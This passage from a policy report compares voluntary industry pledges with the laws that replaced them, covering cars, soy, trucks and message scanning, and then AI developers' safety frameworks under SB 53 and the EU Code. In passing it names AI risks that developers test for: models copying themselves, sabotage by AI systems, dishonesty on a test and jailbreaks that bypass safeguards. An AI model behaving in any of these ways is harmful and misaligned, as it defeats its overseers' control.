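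Some of the dropped commitments on political advertising had also lost their purpose. A separate EU regulation was due to set strict rules for such advertisements from October 2025. Google had already said in November 2024 that it would stop carrying them in the EU, and TikTok had banned them years earlier, so neither company would need a promise to label them.

X, formerly Twitter, left the code in May 2023 and was no longer bound by any of its measures. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The code had also covered advertising archives and researchers' access to data, so on those two subjects the law could be enforced against a company that had left the voluntary arrangement.

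### Carbon dioxide from European cars

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average for all new cars had been 186 grams in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations made matching promises for 2009. The targets were collective, with no penalty and no share assigned to each company, so a carmaker that did nothing could hope its rivals would make up the difference.

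Carmakers missed their voluntary target. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 still emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre on average. The European Commission had concluded by February 2007 that the industry would fall short, and it proposed a law that December. The EU adopted the law in April 2009.

The law looked lenient because it set an average of 130 grams and did not apply in full until 2015, although the EU had wanted for years to get new cars down to 120 grams by 2012. Manufacturers of heavier cars got higher limits, and companies could earn credits for very clean models and for some technologies whose benefits the official test did not measure. Environmental groups had reason to complain that the industry had missed one target and then got seven more years to meet the next.

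Yet the law required almost the same annual progress as the voluntary promise had:

pledge: (186 − 140) ÷ 13 years = 3.5 grams a year

law: (154 − 130) ÷ 7 years = 3.4 grams a year

The main difference was that each manufacturer now had its own target and paid a charge if it missed. For each car sold, the charge was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for every further gram. A company that sold a million cars in 2015 and missed its target by 5 grams would have owed €235 million.

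| Year | Average for new cars, grams per kilometre | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | Starting point for the pledge |
| 2000 | 172 | Pledge in force |
| 2008 | 154 | Pledge's target year: 140 promised |
| 2010 | 140 | Law adopted, limits not yet in force |
| 2013 | 127 | Limits apply to 75% of each company's cars |
| 2015 | 120 | Limits apply to all cars: 130 required |
| 2019 | 122 | Same limit |
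| 2020 | 108 | New limit of 95 begins to apply |

Under the pledge, the official average fell by 2.5 grams a year. From 2008 to 2015 it fell almost twice as fast, by 4.9 grams a year, and the industry as a whole got below 130 grams two years early. The legal target, which had a later date and a fine, achieved more in the official figures than the pledge, which had no fine.

The later rows also support the idea that the law caused much of the change. Progress stopped once the carmakers were comfortably below their limit, and the average rose slightly between 2016 and 2019. It then fell by about 12% in 2020, when a tougher limit took effect. Falling diesel sales and the popularity of larger cars help to explain the rise, and subsidies for electric cars contributed to the fall, but it is unlikely that such a large drop coincided with the new limit by chance.

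The years around 2009 are harder to interpret. The average fell by almost 8 grams that year, before any limit applied. Some of this was probably preparation for the law, since carmakers need years to develop a new model. But the financial crisis had also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, several governments were paying people to scrap old vehicles, and France and other countries had started to tax new cars according to their emissions. All three would have reduced the average even without a European limit.

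More seriously, the official figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared them with fuel consumption on the road and found that real emissions exceeded the official ones by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and by 42% for those sold in 2015. The official average fell from 170 grams to 120 over that period. Adjusted by those percentages, it fell from roughly 185 grams to 170, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement did not occur in actual driving.

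Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test, for example by using special tyres and exploiting its generous tolerances. The financial penalty gave them a strong reason to improve their test results as well as their engines. The large gap between test and road results in 2015 could account for much of the faster progress after 2008, which weakens the claim that the law achieved more than the pledge. However, the pledge relied on the same laboratory test and failed even by that measure. The EU began to replace the test with a more realistic one in 2017.

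### Comparing the four cases

| | British banks | American cigarettes | EU platforms | European cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law left out | Large and late claims, transfers within one bank | Nearly all the code's advertising rules | Specific measures such as fact-checking | The earlier deadline |
| What firms did about it | Signatories still paid part of the excess over the limit | One left within months; enforcement faded | Dropped 31% of measures before audits began | Had already missed the deadline |
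| What the law added | Duties for all firms, shared costs | A warning on every pack, and a bar on stronger rules | Audits, fines and duties that a company cannot leave | A target and a fine for each company |
| Likely effect on the public | Better for most victims, worse for some | Probably a loss until 1970 | Unclear | Better, but by less than official figures show |
| Main competing explanation | Defences that banks had already planned | The FTC's reversal on tar claims | Political change in the United States | Recession, car taxes and test results |

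Whether a law was narrower than the pledge it replaced does not predict the outcome well. The British and car laws both required less than the pledges in some respect, and both probably left the public better off. Each imposed a cost on firms that rose with the harm, through a refund for each fraud victim or a charge for each gram. The cigarette law imposed no such cost. It specified what companies had to print and left them free to advertise much as before.

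This is encouraging for AI laws only where someone can count the result. A bank knows how much its customers lost, and a regulator can add up the refunds. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many dangerous faults an outside tester would have found in a model. Even for cars, where there was a figure, manufacturers reduced measured emissions much more than real ones. A law that fined AI developers for poor scores on a fixed safety test could produce the same response.

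The British case gives some support to the prediction that firms cut back a practice rather than end it. Some banks still refund losses above the legal limit, while others refund nothing above it. The platforms' behavior fits a different prediction, that firms make fewer specific promises when someone is about to check them. Neither case shows how long firms keep up a practice the law doesn't require, because the British figures cover only one year and the platforms' audits are recent.

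Four chosen cases can't show how often any of these outcomes occurs. Failures are easier to find than successes, because companies make news when they leave a code but not when they carry on as before, and few people would commission a study of a handover in which nothing changed. The record may also miss the worst losses, since a company that gradually cuts a practice nobody measures leaves no evidence. Banks and carmakers are well documented largely because regulators were already collecting their figures.

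Judging the effect of each law also requires comparing it with what firms did, not just what they promised. The British code promised careful customers a full refund, so the law's £85,000 limit is a step backwards from that promise, but signatories refunded only 68% of losses in 2023. Carmakers had already missed their promised cut by 14 grams before the 2009 car law, so comparing the law with their promise would wrongly blame it for that shortfall.

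## When law is used against stricter pledges

The American cigarette code fell into disuse even though no law punished companies for following it. Some laws not only omit a pledged measure but make it costly, risky or illegal to keep.

| Position of a company that keeps its stricter promise | Example |
|---|---|
| It is free to do so | SB 53 lets a developer bring in outside testers for every model |
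| It loses money | A Brazilian state withdraws tax breaks from grain traders that refuse soy from newly cleared land |
| It risks a fine or a lawsuit | A competition authority treats a joint pledge as a cartel |
| It may be breaking the law | EU privacy rules restrict the scanning of private messages |
| It is free to do so, but nobody can hold it to the promise | A court stops California from enforcing an agreement with truck makers |

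A penalty can end a practice that a developer would have continued after its pledge expired. Larkfield's rewards for reporting flaws cost $250,000 a year and are still worth $450,000 to the company after the law takes effect. If a state then withdrew a $300,000 tax credit from every developer that offered such rewards, keeping them would cost Larkfield $550,000, which is more than they are worth, so it would stop offering them.

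### The Amazon soy pact

In May 2006 a Greenpeace report linked three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation in the Amazon. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced that their members would not buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon for two years. Those members handled about 90% of the region's soy trade. They kept renewing the pledge, which became known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, and later set its cut-off date for clearing at 22 July 2008.

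Brazil's main forest law, the Forest Code, is more permissive than the pact. A landowner in the Amazon must generally preserve 80% of a property and may clear the rest. The owner of a 1,000-hectare farm could therefore legally clear 200 hectares, but the traders would refuse soy from any part of the farm cleared after the cut-off date. The Code also lets some owners correct past violations, whereas land cleared in breach of the pact stayed excluded indefinitely.

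The law covered more land than the pledge, because the Code applies to a whole property and the pact applied only to the fields where soy grew. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, found at least 627 soy properties in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally during the pact. The traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the pact. Gibbs and colleagues concluded that farmers were more likely to obey the traders than the government, although the pact's smaller scope explains part of the difference.

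When the traders extended the pact to May 2016, they argued that the government would by then be enforcing the Code well enough for the pact to end. Gibbs and colleagues disagreed, noting that the environmental agency had not restricted production on about half of the registered properties with large recent clearings, and that buyers had no simple way to tell which farms complied with the Code. In 2016 the parties agreed to continue the pact until governance was good enough, without setting a date. That condition was a kind of equivalence test, but it had little to do with how the pact ended.

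#### How much forest the pact saved

In the two years before the pact, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share had dropped to about 1%. This doesn't show how much forest the pact saved, because farmers could have planted soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared forest elsewhere, and the government was tightening enforcement at the same time.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, separated these effects with three comparisons. They measured how deforestation changed after 2006, compared that change between land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and then compared the difference with the same difference in the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the pact did not cover. A government crackdown across the whole region would affect both sides of these comparisons, so its effect would largely cancel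 out.

The pact reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by an estimated 35%, give or take 16 percentage points. This saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, give or take 9,000. The pact accounted for only a quarter of the fall in the deforestation rate on such land between 2002 and 2016.

The pledge also relied on the state. Within Mato Grosso, deforestation fell most where the pact's monitors were present and farms were listed in the public property register. It did not measurably fall where both were missing. The monitors used the government's satellite data to find clearings and the register to identify the owners, so replacing public law with private promises would not have worked either.

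Soy growers dispute that the pact saved any forest. Barros (2026), in *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*, reports that their national association relied on a study to that effect before the Supreme Court, and that academics and environmentalists challenged the study. The estimate by Heilmayr and colleagues also has a weakness, since some clearing may have moved to the Cerrado, but their result held when they changed the model and the definition of soy-suitable land.

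#### A tax penalty and a cartel case

Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law against such agreements in 2024. Its main article denies tax benefits and grants of public land to companies that take part in any commitment restricting the expansion of farming on land that environmental law does not specifically protect (quoted by Flávio Dino, the Supreme Court judge in charge of the constitutional challenge to the law, in *Referendo na Medida Cautelar na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7.774 Mato Grosso*).

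The article exempts a company that applies stricter criteria to comply with the law of the country where it sells the product. A trader that refuses soy from cleared land therefore keeps its tax break if a foreign law requires the refusal, but loses it if the trader is only keeping a voluntary pledge.

The state argued that companies could stay in the pact, but that taxpayers did not have to subsidise a private rule that restricted farming on land where the law allowed it. This is a fair point about subsidies in general, but it is weaker here because companies lost the subsidy for promising to be more careful than the law required, while rivals that bought the same crop without such a promise kept it.

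The pact's second problem was competition law. In August 2025 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against two trade associations and 30 trading companies after a complaint from the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress. Its investigators regarded the pact as an agreement among competitors about whom to buy from. They ordered the pact's working group to stop collecting and sharing information about soy purchases, stop its audits and take its documents off the web. Companies faced fines of up to 20% of a year's turnover.

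The tax penalty and the order from CADE's investigators were both due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Dino had suspended the whole Mato Grosso law in December 2024, but in April 2025 he restored its article on tax benefits with effect from that date (Fachin, 2025). In September CADE's council upheld the order but delayed it until the end of the year to allow for talks, according to CADE. In November the Supreme Court suspended court and administrative proceedings about the pact nationwide (STF, 2025), which put the cartel case on hold and left the tax penalty as the more immediate threat.

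The major traders withdrew from the soy moratorium in January 2026. Mato Grosso's governor called this a "victory" and said the Forest Code would now be the benchmark, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). ABIOVE, the association of vegetable oil producers, said that individual companies could stay in the pact if they gave up the tax breaks. A trader that stayed alone would have lost those tax breaks while its rivals bought the soy it refused. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that the pact's website listed no signatories by July.

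On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the pact was constitutional and ended the proceedings against it. The court also upheld the parts of the Mato Grosso and Rondônia laws that withhold tax incentives and land. Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*, explains Dino's reasoning as a balance between companies' freedom to choose what soy to buy and the state's freedom to choose whom to support. The court's president, Edson Fachin, agreed about the pact but thought the tax rules were unconstitutional, because a state should not use taxes to penalise greater environmental protection. Three other judges would have let CADE decide whether the pact was valid.

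CADE closed its investigation that month because of the ruling, according to MLex's *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The companies had won the right to make a joint pledge, but they had already left theirs, and the tax penalty for making one remained. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) notes that ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned. The traders did not return once the cartel case was gone, which suggests that the tax penalty mattered more to them than the case did, although they may also have been glad to leave.

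#### What the traders' exit may cost

*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the pact's end will cause 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The prediction projects the earlier estimate of the pact's effect forward, so the uncertainty in that estimate also applies here. WWF-Switzerland helped fund the work, and WWF's Brazilian branch took part in the court case in support of the pact.

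The predicted loss is still a forecast, and total deforestation has so far fallen. Subtil (2026), in *Decline in deforestation alerts highlights the impact of public policies*, reports that alerts in the Amazon fell by 37.2% between August 2025 and June 2026. This doesn't refute the prediction, because deforestation can fall with better policing and still be higher than it would have been if the pact had continued. Nearly half of those months also came before the traders left.

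Rausch and colleagues note that most of the companies leaving still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation, so they have not necessarily dropped the whole practice. These commitments are weaker because each company monitors its suppliers separately, and a farmer whose soy one trader rejects can sell to another. Mato Grosso's wording, which includes "any other forms" of commitment, might also cover some of these promises.

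Farmers seem to have gained little. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in markets under the pact and in similar nearby markets. Existing soy farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that could legally be cleared, equal to less than 1% of the Amazon's soy area.

### The truck makers' promise to comply regardless

The Clean Air Act generally stops American states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. California can set its own if the federal government grants it a waiver. Opponents often challenge these waivers in court, so the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, wanted a promise that did not depend on a waiver.

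In July 2023 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) reached an agreement called the Clean Truck Partnership with the main American truck and engine makers and their trade association. The manufacturers promised to meet California's standards for cleaner engines and zero-emission trucks whatever the outcome of litigation over the state's federal waivers or its authority. In return, CARB relaxed some of its near-term engine rules, agreed to bring its rules closer to the federal ones from 2027, and promised at least four years' notice of new requirements.

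In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling the waivers that the truck rules depended on. Two months later, four of the manufacturers, Daimler Truck, International, Paccar and Volvo, sued CARB in federal court in Sacramento to be freed from both the standards and the agreement.

The four manufacturers argued that federal law now barred California from enforcing the standards, and that the state could not avoid this by calling them a contract. CARB expected them to comply, but the US Justice Department had told them not to, and it joined the case on their side. California replied that Congress had used the wrong procedure to cancel the waivers. It also said that the manufacturers had made their promise to comply for this kind of situation and had already received the concessions they bargained for. In October 2025 CARB sued the four companies in a California court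 for breaking the agreement.

On 31 October Dena Coggins, a federal judge in Sacramento, barred California from enforcing the partnership while the federal case continued. Her order was a preliminary injunction, which is based on the judge's view of who will probably win and is not a final ruling.

The manufacturers' promise to California referred only to litigation, but an act of Congress ended the waivers. A wider clause would probably not have saved the promise, because it depended on California's right to enforce it. If federal law stops a state from enforcing a standard, a court may well treat a contract to follow the same standard as another way of enforcing it.

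Manufacturers could still have built cleaner trucks and followed California's timetable voluntarily after the resolutions, and the injunction restrained only the state. The four manufacturers chose to leave when they could. Their promise to continue "regardless" therefore failed its first serious test as a legal duty, and it did not show that they wanted to continue for their own reasons.

The AI developers' pact of September 2026 also uses the word "regardless", but only to mean that its controls apply whether or not the law requires them. It has no provision for a law that penalises those controls, and no other party made concessions in return for the pact, as CARB did in its agreement.

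### Scanning messages for child abuse images

For years, several technology companies had voluntarily scanned private messages for images of child sexual abuse. The usual method turns each image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. In the United States, companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports about users in other countries to police in those countries.

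The EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, used to apply mainly to traditional telephone and internet companies. On 21 December 2020, a new definition in EU telecoms law extended it to web-based email and messaging services, which made scanning without users' consent legally doubtful. The change was not intended to stop the scans. The European Commission had proposed a temporary exemption that September, but legislators did not agree on it in time.

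Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some smaller companies continued and accepted the legal risk. Over the next 18 weeks, the American centre counted 58% fewer EU-related reports. One company could have this effect because Facebook had supplied more than nine in ten of the centre's reports worldwide in 2020.

Facebook and Google faced the same law but made different decisions. When a law makes a practice legally doubtful without clearly banning it, each company's decision depends on its lawyers and how much risk it will accept.

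The EU adopted the exemption in July 2021, and Facebook resumed scanning later that year. Legislators hoped to pass a permanent law before the exemption was due to end in August 2024, but they could not agree on one, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted against another extension, and the exemption lapsed. It was then unclear, as it had been in December 2020, whether companies could legally scan.

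The 58% fall is in the number of reports, not the number of children protected. Many reports concern copies of old images, and some concern nothing illegal. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, only about a fifth of the 4,192 reports that Irish police received from the American centre in 2020 contained abuse material. But some reports lead police to people who are abusing children, and nobody can tell in advance which reports will be lost when scanning stops.

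Privacy advocates object that scanning treats every user as a suspect. Scanning is voluntary for the company but not for the people whose messages it reads. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, made this point in November 2020 and called for clear legal limits and safeguards. Mistakes can also be serious. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account and reported him to the police over photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

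That danger is greater with software that looks for new images or for adults grooming children than with software that matches known images, because the first kind relies on guesswork. An exemption limited to known images would keep much of the benefit and avoid many of the errors, but it would still allow innocent people's messages to be scanned.

Mato Grosso's law protected farming from the soy pact, a private environmental rule, whereas the ePrivacy Directive protects the privacy of the users whom the scans affect. A law that obstructs a safety practice may be defending something equally important. EU legislators' mistake in 2020 was letting the new definition take effect before deciding how to treat a practice they knew it would disrupt.

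### When a joint pledge breaks competition law

A company can usually set strict standards for itself without raising an antitrust problem. The risk arises when competitors agree on standards, because the agreement can also limit what they sell, whom they deal with or how hard they compete.

In the United States, agreements among competitors to fix prices or restrict output are almost automatically illegal. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. A good cause is not enough to make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low-priced engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

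European law is a little more open to such agreements. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that a joint sustainability standard is unlikely to break competition rules if it meets certain conditions. Every competitor must be able to join, none may be forced to, and members must be free to exceed the standard. They must not exchange sensitive commercial information unless it is necessary for the standard. The standard must also either cause no significant rise in price or loss of quality, or cover no more than 20% of the market.

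An agreement to do *less* is legally riskier. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. If AI developers agreed that none of them would test beyond a new law's minimum, they would risk the same charge.

The soy and truck cases show how authorities can challenge agreements to do more than the law requires. In Brazil, a CADE commissioner argued that exchanging details of suppliers and sales volumes could reduce competition even if nobody discussed prices. The price comparison by Rausch and colleagues counts against the claim of a buyers' cartel, but CADE closed the case without deciding it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission investigated whether the truck makers had in effect agreed to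 sell fewer diesel trucks. It closed the investigation in August 2025 after the four companies and their association disowned the partnership. An antitrust inquiry can therefore end a pledge without a court finding it illegal.

Politics can influence which agreements the government investigates. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen shortly after they agreed with California on emission limits that the Trump administration opposed. It closed the inquiry a few months later without bringing a case.

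#### The AI developers' commitments

The joint commitments AI developers have made so far carry little antitrust risk. They mostly require each company to examine its own models, and each company can still set its own prices, choose its customers and do more than it promised.

| Term in a joint pledge | Antitrust risk | Where AI developers have agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company tests and secures its own models | Very low | White House pledge, Seoul commitments, 2026 pact |
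| Companies share information about dangers and attacks | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and release plans | White House pledge |
| Each company hires an outside auditor | Low, unless they jointly fix the fees or shut out smaller rivals | 2026 pact |
| Each company withholds a model that fails its own safety limit | Low, because each sets its own limit | Seoul commitments |
| All companies delay their models together | High | None of the three |
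| All companies refuse to deal with a developer that has not signed | High | None of the three |

Information sharing needs the most care in practice. When a company warns that a trick defeats a model's safeguards, other developers can better protect their users. If the company also mentions that it will delay its next model by three months, a rival learns that it can delay too. The 2026 pact promises regular meetings about standards, which create more occasions for companies to reveal such plans.

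Nvidia's membership in the pact adds another risk because the company supplies chips to many AI developers, including other signatories. If the signatories agreed that Nvidia should sell only to companies that pass an audit, a developer that had not passed one could call the agreement a boycott. Nvidia would face much less risk if it set the condition on its own.

The White House's support makes a federal investigation less likely for now, but it does not exempt the agreement from antitrust law. State attorneys general and injured competitors can sue, and a later administration may view the agreement differently. The risk would grow if developers made the agreement stricter. A joint promise to pause when any member finds a dangerous ability could protect the public far more than separate audits, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products.

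## What AI developers did as the first laws arrived

Unlike the Brazilian soy traders, AI developers have been free to keep practices stricter than SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require. It is harder to establish which practices they have cut and whether the laws contributed to those cuts.

### What companies were doing before the laws

Wang and colleagues' scoring of 16 companies is the fullest record of conduct under the White House pledge. It uses evidence up to 31 December 2024, a year before SB 53 took effect. The team searched only documents that the companies had published about themselves, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company 1 or 0 on each of 30 tests. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

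Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Even the three best companies on this commitment (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) showed evidence of only two of the three measures. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

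Because the scores rest on published evidence, they can be too low or too high. A company that guards its weights well scores zero if it publishes nothing about this, and it has a reason not to, because details could help a thief. Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium at the US AI Safety Institute, although Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared anything about risks there. Companies that made no audio or images often got full marks for labelling them.

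The difference between disclosure and practice matters even more after SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report. If someone repeated the exercise today, the average could rise only because the law has made companies write down what they were already doing. The new documents also don't prove that companies do what they describe. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

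Some safety practices were clearly weak well before any law. A year after the pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported an assessment by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and those at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the pledge. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

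### What the signatories said about the pledge

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments to the Biden White House. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* gives their answers.

| Answer | Companies |
|---|---|
| The commitments stand | Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| A general statement about safety or working with government | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
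| No comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No answer reported | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

These answers were a poor guide to what the companies did. Inflection and Scale AI gave clear assurances, but Wang and colleagues gave each a score of only 37%. OpenAI, which had the highest score, referred the reporter to its chief executive's congratulations to Trump.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked for more detail and received some in January 2025. Replying for Amazon, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments", and gave examples such as invisible watermarks in its image and video models. Google responded on each commitment. On protecting model weights, it described its general security framework and an industry coalition but did not say how it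 limited staff access.

In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website, which The Midas Project had noticed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. The removal came about six weeks after Trump took office and before either SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, so the change of government is a more likely cause than any law.

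Anthropic now has a page that groups its safety practices by theme and labels each group with the related pledges. The July 2026 version has labels for the Seoul commitments, a G7 code and several other pledges, but none of its safety practices are labeled with the 2023 White House pledge. The page still includes much of what that pledge covers, such as bounties and testing by outsiders, but readers who want to check the pledge have to compare the two texts themselves.

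### Who signed the EU Code

Developers had to take a clearer position in summer 2025, when the European Commission invited them to sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Seven of the 16 companies that had signed the White House pledge were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which never joined the White House pledge, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

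Meta's refusal fits its record on American bills. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta lobbied against an earlier California safety bill in 2024, opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups, and argued that federal law should override state AI laws. The institute found no public position from xAI on SB 53.

The Act applies whether or not a developer signs the code, so signing is weak evidence of how careful the developer is. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter, and not the ones on transparency and copyright, is more informative because it shows that a company may object more to disclosure than to testing.

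### Voluntary policies and legal documents at five developers

A company that already has a voluntary safety framework can rewrite it to satisfy the law or write a separate document. The choice affects which promises a regulator can enforce.

| Developer | Voluntary document | What happened around the new laws | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 | Side by side |
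| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Published a Frontier Governance Framework about 13 months later | Side by side |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Issued version 3.0 in 2025 and version 3.1 in 2026 | Same document, revised |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | Issued a much longer version 2 in 2026 | Same document, revised |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Issued a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 applied | Replaced |

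*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how these texts changed. It collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, split them into individual commitments, and traced each commitment through 12 revisions at seven companies, recording whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Another 173 changes added new commitments.

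Claude models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, so there is a potential conflict of interest. The repeat runs agreed closely on the direction of the changes, but much less on whether a company had properly announced them.

In one of Zhu's examples, Microsoft linked a reduction directly to regulation. It used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, and in its list of changes it described the new timing as aligning with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both call for a yearly review, but neither stopped Microsoft from holding two a year. This is a small but clear case of a company lowering a voluntary practice to the legal minimum.

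xAI's December 2025 framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. In June 2026 xAI replaced this limit with a general judgement about whether each "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act, is acceptable. The new text is easier for a lawyer to compare with the Act, but outsiders can no longer use a test score to check whether xAI is following it. xAI did not explain the change, but it may have wanted to avoid a promise that a regulator could easily show it had broken.

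Meta changed its response to a model that reaches its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and disclosed the change. It added 57 commitments in the same revision, far more than any other company in the study. Google DeepMind weakened many more commitments than it strengthened in version 3.0, then strengthened ten and weakened six in version 3.1.

As with the EU's disinformation code, weaker promises do not always mean weaker practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) makes the same point, though it found less specific commitments in new versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. A company might also drop a promise because it was badly designed.

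### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it argued that by making existing transparency practices compulsory, the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning them as competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its best-known promise, which SB 53 had never required.

The two documents now cover different dangers.

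| Danger | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed in February 2026 | Yes |
| Hacking | Removed in February 2026 | Yes |
| Sabotage by an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, by July 2026 |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Not listed |

Here the law covered some of what the voluntary policy dropped. Anyone who read only the policy would think Anthropic had stopped assessing nuclear risks, but its SB 53 framework still included them. The last row is more worrying, because a future revision of the policy could drop that subject without affecting the compliance framework.

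#### The promise to pause

The policy originally divided models into levels of danger, each with its own required safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

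Anthropic's promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. The exception was limited to extreme emergencies in 2023, but Anthropic widened it in the second version of its policy, in October 2024.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. Once models reached a higher level of danger, the old policy required security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing their weights. The new policy only recommends this. Anthropic still promises to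 delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though that is when a delay would hurt it least.

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and found that the company had weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them. It also added 26 new ones. One commitment became less specific when it moved into the compliance framework. The old policy called for sample-based audits of security controls and regular independent attacks by well-known experts. In the framework, Anthropic states only that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. However, California can probably enforce the new commitment, whereas the old one was voluntary.

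#### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger level, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments, especially the US government, had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might not be able to achieve some safeguards needed for future models alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

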